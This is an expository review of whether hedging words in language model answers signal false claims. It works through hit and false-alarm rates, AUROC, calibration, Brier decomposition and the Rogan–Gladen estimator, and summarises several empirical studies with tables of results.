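# Hedging in language model outputs as a signal of error: single claims and overall error rates

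## What hedges are and how they are counted

Hedges are words and phrases, such as "might", "probably" and "I think", that lower a speaker's stated commitment to a claim. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write them too. Readers tend to take such a word as a warning, and a body of research now tests how far the warning deserves trust. An invented answer about a Scottish bridge is enough to set out the problem:

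> The Forth Bridge is a railway bridge in Scotland. It opened in 1890. I think John Fowler and Benjamin Baker designed it. Construction took five years. The longest span is probably about 610 metres.

The answer makes five claims, each of which a reader could check separately. The claims about the designers and the span are hedged. The claims about the construction time and the span are false. The work took about eight years, not five, and the longest spans measure about 520 metres. The hit rate is the share of false claims that are hedged, here one in two, because the claim about the span is hedged and the claim about the construction time is not. The false-alarm rate is the share of true claims that are hedged, here one in three, because only the claim about the designers is hedged.

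Hedging could signal error in two ways. Over many answers, single claims with a hedge may turn out false more often than claims without one. A model's hedging rate, the share of its claims that carry a hedge, may also rise with its error rate, the share of its claims that are false. For example, if the same model is then asked about obscure bridges and its error rate doubles, its hedging rate may go up as well. The first relationship doesn't guarantee the second, because a model could place most of its hedges on its weaker claims and still hedge no more often when it is wrong twice as often.

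A language model produces hedges such as "probably" the same way it produces any other word. It writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the question and the text so far, and the software picks one. No separate component checks the claim and then chooses wording to match, although training may still have linked hedging words to less reliable claims.

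Language models are trained in two broad stages. The model first learns to predict enormous amounts of human writing, and picks up people's hedging habits from it. In post-training, developers then adjust the model using example answers and judgments of which answers people prefer. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes the purpose of this stage as fitting the output to human expectations and styles of communication. Post-training can also directly affect how much the model hedges. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) cites earlier evidence that reward models, which score answers during post-training, tend to favour high confidence.

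### Fuzzy claims and doubtful speakers

In *Hedges* (1973), the linguist George Lakoff criticized logicians for treating sentences as simply true or false, which he called a convenient fiction. Many concepts have blurred edges. A penguin, for example, is a less typical bird than a robin. Expressions such as "sort of" and "strictly speaking" adjust how closely something has to fit a category. Vlasyan quotes Lakoff's definition of hedges as "words whose job is to make things fuzzier or less fuzzy".

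Later linguists focused on the speaker rather than the concept. According to Terranova and colleagues, Bruce Fraser (2010) described hedging as a way to show how far one commits oneself to the truth of a statement. An older study of how physicians talk to each other (Prince, Frader and Bosk, 1982) covers both ideas by sorting hedges into two types. *Training LLMs to Recognize Hedges in Spontaneous Narratives* (Paige, Soubki and colleagues, 2024) describes these types. Approximators, such as "about" and "sort of", make the content less exact. Shields change the speaker's relation to the content, either by showing doubt ("I think his feet were blue") or by passing responsibility to someone else ("according to her estimates").

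The difference between an approximator and a shield matters when counting errors. If a museum owns 41 paintings by Turner, "The museum owns about 40" is true, but "I think the museum owns 40" is false. The approximator "about" widens the claim and makes it harder to get wrong, while the shield "I think" leaves the claim unchanged and only lowers the speaker's commitment to it. A study that counts "about" as a hedge will therefore include these wider claims in its hedged group, which will look more accurate than it should. For measuring error, the relevant hedges are those that lower commitment. An error rate also requires treating every claim as either true or false, which is Lakoff's convenient fiction. In the last sentence of the bridge answer, "probably" is a hedge in this sense and "about" is not.

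### Hedges that carry no doubt

In human speech, hedges of commitment carry information. Paige and colleagues review an experiment in which people tried to recall the answers to trivia questions. Those with only a weak feeling of knowing an answer voiced more doubt, and a later multiple-choice test showed that the feeling was accurate. Other experiments found that listeners interpreted this doubt correctly, and readers bring that experience of human speech to a chatbot's answers.

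People also hedge when they have no doubt. A tutor who has spotted a mistake might say "you might want to look at line three again" to spare the student's feelings. Paige and colleagues cite a study of peer tutoring in which students solved more problems when their tutors hedged. Customs also differ between languages, so the same fact could be hedged in one language and not in another. Terranova and colleagues note that Japanese speakers soften statements to avoid sounding too assertive, while speakers of German, Mandarin and Hindi lean towards strengthening expressions.

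A hedge can come from caution about liability, as when a lawyer writes "this may not apply in your jurisdiction" about a rule she knows by heart, or from the conventions of a genre, as with "these results suggest" in a research paper. Hedging is perhaps most common in moral advice. In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026), nine models defended their verdicts on 200 dilemmas with no clearly right answer. About 97 percent of the defences contained at least one word such as "might", "may" or "perhaps", so the presence of such a word does little to distinguish one defence from another.

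Hedges can also describe uncertainty in the world rather than the speaker's doubt. If a drug makes some patients feel sick and not others, a speaker can say "The drug may cause nausea" with confidence, and removing "may" would make the claim less accurate. Similarly, "Three tosses of a fair coin will probably produce at least one head" correctly describes a chance of seven in eight, and the speaker need not be unsure of anything. These kinds of hedges give a reader no reason to think that a claim is false. They appear in true and false claims alike, so a study that counts them together with expressions of doubt will find a weaker link between hedging and error than if it counted expressions of doubt alone.

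### Refusals, disclaimers and numbers

A refusal makes no claim, so it can't be true or false. "I'm not sure" is a refusal on its own, but it is a hedge when a claim follows it, as in "I'm not sure, but I think it was 1961." *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), a study of how people answer questions about films, counts a bare "I'm not sure" as withholding judgment.

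Requests for clarification cause the same problem. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five models 142 factual questions, once in full and once with a key detail removed. Many replies only asked for the missing detail ("I'm not sure which team you're referring to"), and both coders had marked these as wrong answers. The researchers rechecked 468 replies with such language and reclassified 247 of them as abstentions. Under the original labels, a reasonable request for clarification that included "I'm not sure" would have counted as a hedged wrong answer.

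Unlike a hedge, a general disclaimer such as "I am an AI and can make mistakes" applies equally to every claim in an answer, so it cannot help a reader choose among them. If it appears under every answer, it also cannot indicate a change in the error rate. Safety warnings differ from hedges too. A warning against mixing bleach and ammonia is about the danger of the chemicals, not the chance that the model is wrong.

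Numerical confidence, as in "I am 80 percent sure", is a separate measurement from hedging, although it is the closest one and some studies treat the two as interchangeable. Tao and colleagues measured the confidence of 80 models in three ways: the hedging in each model's words, a number it stated on request, and the probabilities it had assigned to its own tokens. The three measures differed in quality, and a result about stated numbers does not apply to hedging in words.

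### Word lists, human coders and judge models

The simplest way to count hedges is to search for words and phrases on a list. The list published by Henselmans and colleagues includes "might", "may", "perhaps", "arguably" and "presumably", with a separate group for "I think", "I believe" and similar phrases. Such a search counts "may" even when it gives permission and "could" even when it describes an ability, so the researchers treat their figure for these words as an upper bound on real hedging. It also misses hedges that are not on the list. This list omits "probably" and "likely", so in the bridge answer a search would find "I think" but miss the hedge on the span, which is the one that marks an error. A longer list can still miss hedges. When Terranova and colleagues compared model-written English expressions of confidence with a standard list of hedging terms from 1998, 67.5 percent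 contained at least one term from it. Some of the rest expressed high confidence and so were not hedges, but probably not all.

Human coders can use context, provided they agree on what they are looking for. In a study by Sadi and colleagues, two of the researchers sorted answers into three levels: "hedged" for wording such as "I think" or "might", "assertive" for wording such as "definitely", and "qualified" in between. Their first attempt gave a Cohen's kappa of 0.498, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. After they reread the definitions and scored the answers again, kappa rose to 1.0. However, the definitions still placed "likely" in the middle level, which was also the default for plain statements, so "It is likely Geronimo" and "It is Geronimo" received the same code. Since 73.2 percent of all wrong answers fell into this level, the study's count of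 errors without a hedge includes an unknown number that did contain a softening word.

Coders who agree can still make the same mistakes, or make mistakes in the parts that nobody checks. When Paige and colleagues annotated retellings of a cartoon for hedges, two coders reached a kappa of 0.985 on a sample. The researchers then trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to find hedges, and examined 100 cases where its output differed from the human labels. The human coding was wrong in 34 of them, mostly over "like", "just" and vague endings such as "and stuff".

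The method most common in recent work hands the job to a second language model, which reads an answer and scores its decisiveness: how confident the claim sounds from its wording alone, from 0 to 1. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, define the score as the probability that someone would give to the claim after reading only the response. They wanted a scale because a yes-or-no count treats "almost certainly" and "I doubt it" as the same thing. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, checked such a judge against a survey in which people gave the probability that they took each of 16 phrases to express. Six of the phrases show the pattern:

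| Phrase | Median human reading | Middle half of human readings | Judge model's mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 0.95 | 0.90–0.98 | 0.93 |
| Highly likely | 0.90 | 0.80–0.95 | 0.90 |
| Probably | 0.70 | 0.60–0.75 | 0.68 |
| About even | 0.50 | 0.50–0.50 | 0.55 |
| Probably not | 0.25 | 0.15–0.30 | 0.33 |
| Improbable | 0.10 | 0.05–0.22 | 0.12 |

The judge's mean fell within the middle half of the human readings for 13 of the 16 phrases. Judging running text was much harder. Liu and Cohan tested eight judge models on 800 passages that people had rated for decisiveness. The models' scores correlated with the human ratings at between 0.51 and 0.68, so even the best judge accounted for less than half of the variation in those ratings.

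A judge's scores may also reflect something other than hedging. Tao and colleagues noticed that small models often ignored the required answer format or left out any sign of uncertainty, and that their judge tended to score these replies as highly uncertain. Many of these replies were also wrong, so the small models seemed good at flagging their own errors when the judge had only picked up bad formatting. Newer models can be unreliable judges too. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* reports that a plan to use GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to check the coding of people's replies was abandoned because both proved unreliable at the task.

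### Hedges on request

Much of the research on hedging uses hedges that the researchers asked for. Liu and Cohan instructed their models to convey uncertainty "by precisely hedging your answer" and to return only the hedged answer. This is a reasonable way to collect enough hedges to study, and it can show whether a model is able to put them in the right places. It shows much less about whether the amount of hedging rises and falls with the error rate, because the instruction largely determines that amount.

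Yona and colleagues asked five models from OpenAI and Google to answer factual questions succinctly and fully, and none of them hedged. Some hedges appeared when the researchers also asked the models to hedge when uncertain. The 2026 models that Sadi and colleagues tested hedged a minority of their answers without being asked, so the 2024 finding no longer holds in general. Both studies asked for brief answers, though, which may have led the models to leave out hedges that ordinary chatbot users would see.

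Asking models to hedge also changes which claims can be counted. In the experiment by Yona and colleagues, the models declined about 1 percent of questions under the plain instruction and about 10 percent when asked to hedge. If they would have got the declined questions wrong, the request to hedge removed errors from the sample as well as adding hedges.

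## How hedges can mark the weaker claims and still miss a rise in errors

Discrimination is how well hedges separate false claims from true ones within one setting, such as a fixed set of questions put to one version of a model. Researchers often summarise it with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen false claim sounds less certain than a randomly chosen true one, with ties counted as half. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. Calibration is how closely the confidence expressed matches the share of claims that are true. If a calibrated speaker makes 50 claims with 80 percent confidence, about 40 of them are true.

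Discrimination depends only on the order of the claims, from most to least certain. Suppose a model gives three claims a 4, 20 and 60 percent chance of being wrong, and someone halves all three figures. The order stays the same, so the AUROC does too. But if the original figures were right, the new ones understate every risk by half. No strictly increasing transformation of the scores changes the AUROC, which *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018) counts among the measure's desirable properties. A good AUROC is therefore no evidence that confidence is at the right level.

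*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) gives a medical example, comparing two models that predict a person's ten-year risk of heart disease. In a study of two million British patients, their AUROCs were almost identical, at 0.771 and 0.776, but the model with the higher score overestimated risk. At the usual treatment threshold of 20 percent, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, against 110 for the well-calibrated model.

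Calibration doesn't guarantee discrimination either. A forecaster who announces the long-run frequency of rain every morning is calibrated but doesn't help people decide which days to carry an umbrella. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated both kinds of failure with questions of varying difficulty. One method gave every answer 50 percent confidence, equal to the overall accuracy, and had a calibration error of zero and an AUROC of 0.50. Another randomly gave each answer full or zero confidence, with full confidence more likely on easier questions. It had an AUROC of 0.67, but its average gap between confidence and accuracy was 33 percentage points.

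Real language models can show the same split in their numerical confidence. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports strong discrimination across several model families, but also high calibration error. Confidence fell towards zero when accuracy was low and jumped to nearly one when accuracy passed a certain level.

The crudest kind of calibration, whether average confidence matches overall accuracy, is the most relevant to a shift in the overall error rate. Van Calster and colleagues call this "mean calibration" or "calibration-in-the-large". They note that it is uninformative when developers test a disease-risk model on the data they built it from, because the two averages match anyway. The mismatch appears when the model is used in a population where the disease is rarer or more common. Hedges could mislead in the same way when a reader learns what they mean in one setting and reads them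 in another.

### The hedging rate

Three quantities determine the hedging rate, h. They are the error rate, e, the hit rate, H, and the false-alarm rate, F. False claims make up a share e of all claims, and a share H of them carry a hedge, so they contribute eH to the hedging rate. True claims make up the remaining 1 − e and contribute (1 − e)F. Adding the two gives:

> h = eH + (1 − e)F = F + e(H − F)

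If the hedged share of false claims (H) and the hedged share of true claims (F) stay constant, the overall hedged share (h) rises linearly with the error rate, from F when every claim is true to H when every claim is false. The slope is H − F, so when this gap is small, even a large rise in errors adds few hedges.

Suppose a model has a hit rate of 25 percent and a false-alarm rate of 10 percent, close to the 24.7 and 11.1 percent that Sadi and colleagues measured. It makes 1,000 claims in an easy setting, of which 100 are false, and 1,000 in a hard setting, of which 300 are false.

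| | Easy setting | Hard setting |
|---|---|---|
| False claims with a hedge | 25 | 75 |
| True claims with a hedge | 90 | 70 |
| **All hedges** | **115** | **145** |
| False claims without a hedge | 75 | 225 |
| True claims without a hedge | 810 | 630 |
| Error rate among hedged claims | 21.7% | 51.7% |
| Error rate among unhedged claims | 8.5% | 26.3% |

Errors triple from the easy setting to the hard one, while hedges rise by about a quarter. The number of unhedged errors goes from 75 to 225. An unhedged claim in the hard setting is more likely to be false than a hedged claim in the easy one.

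This happens because most hedges in the easy setting are on true claims. The 200 extra errors add 50 hedges, but having 200 fewer true claims removes 20. If the model never hedged a true claim, F would be zero, h would equal eH, and hedges would triple along with errors. Hedges on true claims therefore hide the rise in errors as well as wasting the reader's attention. In an answer of 20 claims, the average number of hedges would go from 2.3 to 2.9, a change that a reader would be unlikely to notice.

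The AUROC stays the same throughout. It is calculated over pairs of one random false claim and one random true claim, with ties counted as half. Only the false claim has a hedge in 0.25 × 0.90 = 22.5 percent of pairs. Both claims or neither have a hedge in another 70 percent, which adds 35 percent and brings the total to 0.575. Muschelli (2019), in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*, proves the general rule for yes-or-no marks, which in the terms used here is (H + 1 − F)/2. This formula doesn't include the error rate, so a researcher who tested the model in both settings would report the same discrimination for each.

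Muschelli also warns that the treatment of ties matters a great deal for such marks. One command in the statistics package Stata gives ties no credit, which would lower the example's score from 0.575 to 0.225. Even when ties count as half, the AUROC depends only on the gap between H and F. A model that hedges nearly everything, with H at 95 percent and F at 80 percent, would also score 0.575, as would a model that hedges only wrong claims, with H at 15 percent and F at zero.

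### What a hedge is worth to the reader

H and F are how often a hedge appears when a claim is false and when it is true. A reader has to work in the other direction, judging from the hedge whether the claim is true. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) criticizes medical research on this point. A doctor choosing a treatment needs the chance of illness given the test result, but the curve behind the AUROC plots the chance of a test result given illness or health.

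*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) defines the likelihood ratio for a positive test as the chance of a positive result in someone with the disease, divided by the chance in someone without it. Multiplying the odds of disease before the test by this ratio gives the odds after a positive result. For hedges the ratio is H/F, here 2.5. In the easy setting, the odds that a claim is false start at 1 to 9, and a hedge raises them to 2.5 to 9, a probability of 21.7 percent, as in the table. In the hard setting, they start at 3 to 7 and rise to 7.5 to 7, or 51.7 percent.

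A hedge therefore multiplies the odds of error by 2.5 in both settings. A reader who knows that the error rate has risen to 30 percent can still use hedges as well as before, by applying that factor to the new odds. A reader who doesn't know will think a hedged claim has a 22 percent chance of being false when the chance is actually 52 percent.

Unhedged claims cause more trouble because there are so many of them. The absence of a hedge multiplies the odds of error by (1 − H)/(1 − F) = 0.75/0.90, which lowers them by only a sixth. Unhedged claims seem safe almost entirely because the error rate in the setting is low, and they lose that apparent safety when the rate rises. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* describes the same effect in testing for disease, where a negative result is less reassuring the more common the disease is.

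A reader used to the easy setting expects 21.7 percent of hedged claims and 8.5 percent of unhedged claims to be false. In the easy setting, this reader correctly expects 10 percent of all claims to be false. Given the mix of hedged and unhedged claims in the hard setting, the reader expects 10.4 percent to be false, but the true rate is 30 percent. Even if every claim in the hard setting were hedged, the reader would expect only 21.7 percent to be false.

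### Splitting the score

The Brier score, proposed in 1950 for judging forecasts, measures the damage in one number. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. The event here is that a claim is false. In 1973 Murphy showed that the score splits into three parts, which Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, writes as:

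> Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Uncertainty is e(1 − e) and depends only on the overall error rate, e. Resolution is the average squared distance between each group's error rate and the overall rate, with groups weighted by size. The groups here are hedged and unhedged claims, and higher resolution is better. Reliability is the average squared distance between each group's forecast and its actual error rate. Despite the name, a larger value is worse, and a calibrated forecaster scores zero.

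For the reader who brings expectations from the easy setting to the hard one, the parts are:

| | Easy setting | Hard setting |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 0.090 | 0.210 |
| Resolution | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Reliability | 0.000 | 0.040 |
| **Brier score** | **0.088** | **0.242** |

Resolution goes up because hedged and unhedged claims now differ more in their error rates, but the reader's forecasts still get much worse. Part of that is unavoidable, since events with a 30 percent chance are harder to forecast than events with a 10 percent chance. The 0.040 is avoidable, because a reader who knew the new error rate and used the hedges would score 0.202 instead of 0.242. A reader who knew the new rate but ignored the hedges would still do better than 0.242, forecasting 30 percent for every claim and scoring 0.210.

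Siegert shows that reliability equals the improvement a forecaster gains by replacing each forecast with the frequency actually observed for it. Zhu and Ebert point out that statistical correction of weather forecasts can always repair their reliability in principle but can't improve their resolution. Correcting hedges this way requires error rates from the new setting, which the reader lacks.

### How the total can stay completely flat

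So far H and F have been constant and the hedging rate has risen a little, but it need not rise at all. Suppose a writer always hedges the shakiest 15 percent of claims, perhaps because they think more hedging would make the prose worse. Suppose also that the writer ranks claims perfectly, with every false claim below every true one. Out of 1,000 claims, 150 are hedged. If 100 claims are false, the writer hedges all of them and 50 true claims. If 300 are false, the writer hedges 150 of them and leaves the other 150 unhedged. The number of false claims has tripled, but the number of hedges is the same, even though the ranking is perfect in both cases.

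The formula still holds for this writer, because it only adds up claims, but H falls from 100 to 50 percent and F falls from about 6 percent to zero. If the writer always hedges 15 percent of claims, H has to fall once the error rate passes 15 percent, because there are then more errors than hedges.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) studies language models that place pieces in a task shared with a human helper. It considers a rule that would hedge whenever the model's measured uncertainty was above its median. The rule would hedge 57 to 68 percent of wrong placements and 41 to 48 percent of correct ones. Recalculating the median for each new setting would make the rule hedge about half of the placements every time, however many were wrong. With a median carried over from an earlier setting, the number of hedges could grow.

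The total number of hedges can also stay flat if hedging becomes less common on true and false claims alike. Suppose that in the hard setting the model hedges 20 percent of false claims instead of 25, and 8 percent of true ones instead of 10. It then produces 60 + 56 = 116 hedges, one more than in the easy setting, although errors have tripled. The likelihood ratio is still 2.5, and the AUROC falls only slightly, from 0.575 to 0.56. An update that made a model's style slightly more confident and also made it less accurate would be enough to cause this.

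H and F can also change in ways that help the reader. Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated a disease defined by a cut-off on a continuous scale, such as blood sugar, and a test that measures the scale with some error. When they shifted the whole population upwards and left the cut-off alone, the disease became more common, and the test flagged a larger share of both the sick and the healthy. A model that hedged whenever its confidence fell below a fixed level could behave the same way, provided that harder questions lowered its confidence in its claims generally. If H rose to 40 percent and F to 15 percent in the hard setting, there would be 225 hedges, almost twice as many as in the easy one. Such a model would judge each claim by a constant standard, whereas the fixed-share writer judges it against the other claims in the same text.

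### Working back from hedges to errors

Rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the error rate from the hedging rate, with no need to check any claims in the new setting:

> e = (h − F)/(H − F)

With 145 hedges in 1,000 claims, the formula gives (0.145 − 0.10)/0.15 = 0.30, the correct answer. Epidemiologists call it the Rogan–Gladen estimator, with H as the test's sensitivity and 1 − F as its specificity. In *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), Rogan and Gladen showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have a disease, and gave the adjustment. *Enhanced Inference for Finite Population Sampling-Based Prevalence Estimation with Misclassification Errors* (2023) also cites a 1970 discussion of it by Levy and Kass.

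The estimate is imprecise because dividing by H − F multiplies any error in h by about 6.7, so one additional hedge per 100 claims raises the estimated error rate by almost 7 percentage points. Even if a researcher knows H and F exactly and counts hedges in 1,000 independent claims from the hard setting, the 95 percent interval for the error rate runs from roughly 15 to 45 percent. Getting within 5 points either way would take about 8,500 claims. Checking the truth of about 320 claims directly would be just as precise.

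In practice H and F are also estimates, which adds more noise. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to HIV tests among pregnant participants in an East African study. Twelve of 225 people tested positive, or 5.3 percent. The corrected estimate was 2.4 percent, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The test was good, with a gap between H and F of 0.91, but its false-alarm rate was estimated from only 32 uninfected people in a validation group. If H equals F, the estimate fails, because the hedging rate is then the same at every error rate.

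The estimate also requires H and F to stay the same in the new setting, which more data can't ensure. In the case where they fell to 20 and 8 percent, the old values give an estimated error rate of 10.7 percent from 116 hedges, when the real rate is 30 percent. In the case where they rose to 40 and 15 percent, the estimate is 83 percent. If they fell further, to 15 and 6 percent, the model would produce 87 hedges and the estimate would be below zero. A reader could tell from a negative error rate that something had changed, but not from 10.7 percent, which is a plausible rate.

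Machine learning researchers use the same method to estimate how common each category is in new data. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) applies it to classifiers with any number of categories. *Graph-Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (2025) states the assumption behind it, which is that the categories may become more or less common, but the cases within each category must look the same as before. For hedges, this means that false claims in the new setting must be of the same sort as in the old one. Harder questions might meet this condition if they only add more of the usual mistakes. The assumption looks much less safe when a model has confidently learned something false, or when its developers have changed how it writes.

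Correcting the scores of AI judges, which are models that grade other models' answers, can give wrong results. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends the Rogan–Gladen adjustment. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when researchers measure a judge's accuracy on one model's answers and reuse it for another's. On biology questions, the same judge's gap corresponding to H − F was 0.18 for one model's answers and 0.53 for the other's. Reusing the figures could lead researchers to conclude confidently that the better model was worse. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations in which an automated judge flagged no defects. The Rogan–Gladen estimate was zero or less, but human reviewers had confirmed 23 defects.

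### What would refute the claim

Testing whether hedges miss a global shift requires two settings with clearly different error rates, checked claims from both, and hedges that the model wrote without being asked. If the error rate among unhedged claims stays close to its old level while the overall error rate rises, the hedges did not miss that shift in that model. In the example, the model could achieve this by hedging 250 of the 300 false claims and 160 of the 700 true ones. That would raise the number of hedges from 115 to 410 and leave 590 unhedged claims, of which 8.5 percent would be false. About 61 percent of the hedged claims would be false, so the hedges would also need stronger wording to be calibrated.

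Evidence against the claim would also include a relationship between hedging rates and error rates that was fitted in some settings and accurately predicted error rates in others. A high AUROC in one setting would not be evidence against it. A rise from 115 hedges to 145 would not be either, even in a sample large enough to rule out chance, because the formula gives that rise when three-quarters of all errors carry no hedge.

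## Whether hedged claims are wrong more often

Most studies that check hedged claims for accuracy find that they are wrong more often than unhedged ones. The difference is usually moderate, and in ordinary answers most errors are unhedged. The most useful evidence concerns hedges that models add without being asked, since chatbot users normally see that kind.

### Unprompted hedges in short answers

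Sadi and colleagues publicly registered their hypotheses and analysis plan before scoring any answers, which makes it harder to choose a convenient analysis afterwards. One hypothesis was that a model still sounds confident when it is wrong. They tested five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run: Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Next-80B and Nemotron 3 Super. The 142 questions came from existing tests and covered trivia, geography, clinical knowledge, a little law and popular misconceptions. Each question was asked once in full and once with a key detail missing. The models were told to answer "accurately and concisely" and were not asked to hedge.

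The models attempted 1,169 answers, and otherwise declined or asked for clarification. The published percentages imply these counts:

| | Wrong | Right | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 128 | 72 | 64.0% |
| Not hedged | 390 | 579 | 40.2% |

The models hedged 24.7 percent of their wrong answers (the hit rate) and 11.1 percent of their correct ones (the false-alarm rate), so a hedge multiplied the odds of error by about 2.2. The absence of a hedge lowered those odds by only about 15 percent. The hit rate varied considerably between models. Gemma 4 31B hedged 39 percent of its wrong answers, while Nemotron 3 Super hedged less than 18 percent.

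Discarding every hedged answer would remove 17 percent of the answers and cut the error rate from 44.3 to 40.2 percent. Hedging predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.56, only a little better than guessing.

These figures are based on human coding, which took two attempts. The second attempt still grouped "likely" with plain statements, so a few of the 390 errors counted as unhedged may contain a softening word.

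The 247 replies that the researchers reclassified as abstentions matter more. If they had all stayed in the data as hedged errors, the hit rate (the share of errors that the models hedged) would have been 49 percent instead of 25.

The setting was also unusual in ways that could affect the result. The error rate of 44 percent is high, partly because 14 of the questions referred to answer options the models never saw. More than 90 percent of the attempts at those questions were wrong. The researchers also switched off step-by-step reasoning or set it to the lowest level available, and models that reason at length before answering might hedge differently.

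### Hedges of different strengths

Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, compared several strengths of wording. They studied systems that look up facts before answering and may find wrong ones. Their benchmark, GRACE, takes questions about facts in the Wikidata database and presents each with four sets of retrieved facts: correct, incomplete, wrong, or correct mixed with wrong. The system's answer first reports what the retrieved facts say and then what the model itself believes, introduced by "As far as I know". The researchers grouped these statements of belief by their wording and checked how many were right:

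| Wording | Qwen3.5-35B: answers | Right | Llama 3.1 8B: answers | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I am confident", "certainly" | 626 | 79.9% | 1,025 | 70.9% |
| "I believe", "likely" | 120 | 41.7% | 484 | 51.2% |
| "Not sure", "possibly" | 99 | 28.3% | 237 | 30.0% |
| No hedge word | 1,758 | 58.7% | 712 | 61.1% |

For both models, accuracy fell with each step down in stated confidence. But plain statements were right much less often than statements marked "I am confident", so a reader shouldn't treat a missing hedge as a sign of confidence. Plain statements made up 67 percent of Qwen's answers and 29 percent of Llama's.

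Only the wording in the middle two rows of the table lowers commitment and so counts as hedging. Of Qwen's hedged answers, 64 percent were wrong, compared with 36 percent of its other answers. For Llama, the figures were 56 and 33 percent. These gaps resemble the one that Sadi and colleagues found, but Llama hedged much more often than Qwen. It hedged 41 percent of its wrong answers and 22 percent of its right ones, while Qwen hedged 14 and 5 percent.

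The model used these hedges because it was instructed to. Before answering, it listed facts it believed to be relevant. A small separate network, trained on similar notes known to be true or false, estimated how likely each note was to be true, then adjusted the estimate for how useful the note would be. Software turned the result into a phrase: "I am confident" from 0.8 upwards, "I believe" from 0.5 to 0.8, and "I am not sure, but possibly" below 0.5. The answering model received the notes with these phrases attached and was instructed to match its hedges to them.

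The falling accuracy in the table therefore mainly reflects how well the separate network judged the notes and how faithfully the model copied the phrases. It shows that hedges can carry information about error, but it doesn't show that models place them well unaided. The hedges also helped the model itself. When the researchers labelled every note "I am confident" instead, the system's score (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones) fell by 7.1 points with Qwen and 9.3 with Llama.

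Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found a gap of similar size in an older experiment, in which they asked models to say how certain they were. For *Relying on the Unreliable*, they put 284 multiple-choice questions to nine models from 2023 or earlier, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. They used 49 prompts, 40 of which asked for expressions of certainty or uncertainty. Answers with a phrase such as "I'm certain" were wrong 47 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for answers with a phrase such as "I'm not sure". Random guessing would have been wrong 75 percent of the time. The models used phrases of certainty in 20 percent of answers and phrases of doubt in 14 percent.

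The 47 percent figure comes from older models, so it is weak evidence of how often current models are wrong when they answer confidently. It also covers only answers with an added phrase expressing certainty, and the GRACE results show that such answers can differ a lot from plain statements.

### Wording compared with other signals

Hedging is one of several signals that could separate right answers from wrong ones. Tao and colleagues made the broadest comparison, testing 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 multiple-choice questions in subjects from mathematics to law. Each reply contained a short explanation, the letter of the chosen option and a confidence from 0 to 100. They prompted the models to convey any uncertainty by "precisely hedging" the answer, so these hedges were requested too. Software removed the number, and a judge model scored how certain the rest of the reply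 sounded.

Averaged over all the models, wording beat stated numbers and token probabilities, with an AUROC roughly 10 percent higher than the next best signal. Individual models give a less favourable picture:

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC: wording | AUROC: stated number | AUROC: token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 17.5% | 0.754 | 0.513 | 0.514 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 26.3% | 0.760 | 0.495 | 0.486 |
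| GPT-4.1 nano | 63.5% | 0.781 | 0.712 | 0.698 |
| Grok 3 | 77.4% | 0.774 | 0.790 | 0.703 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78.2% | 0.747 | 0.755 | n/a |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.1% | 0.748 | 0.748 | 0.684 |
| DeepSeek reasoner | 84.6% | 0.741 | 0.776 | n/a |

Wording has its largest lead among weak models, but the judge tended to score those models' badly formatted replies as uncertain, so much of the lead may have nothing to do with hedging. For the stronger models in the table, a stated confidence number separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as wording did, or slightly better. Wording beat token probabilities for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3, but the researchers averaged those probabilities over the whole reply, most of which is explanation. The probability of the chosen option alone might have done better.

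Another doubt is that the judge saw the question along with the reply. It could have recognised some wrong answers and scored them lower, although its instructions were to consider only how certain the reply sounded. The researchers also dropped 17 percent of replies, on average, because they couldn't extract an answer or a confidence from them.

For one model family, Qwen3, the researchers also asked each question ten more times and counted how often the new answers contradicted the original. With the 32-billion-parameter model, this measure had an AUROC of 0.817, against 0.705 for wording. With the smallest model, it did worse than wording, at 0.628 against 0.763, though the formatting problem makes that result hard to trust. Asking repeatedly takes about eleven times as much computation as reading the hedges in a single answer.

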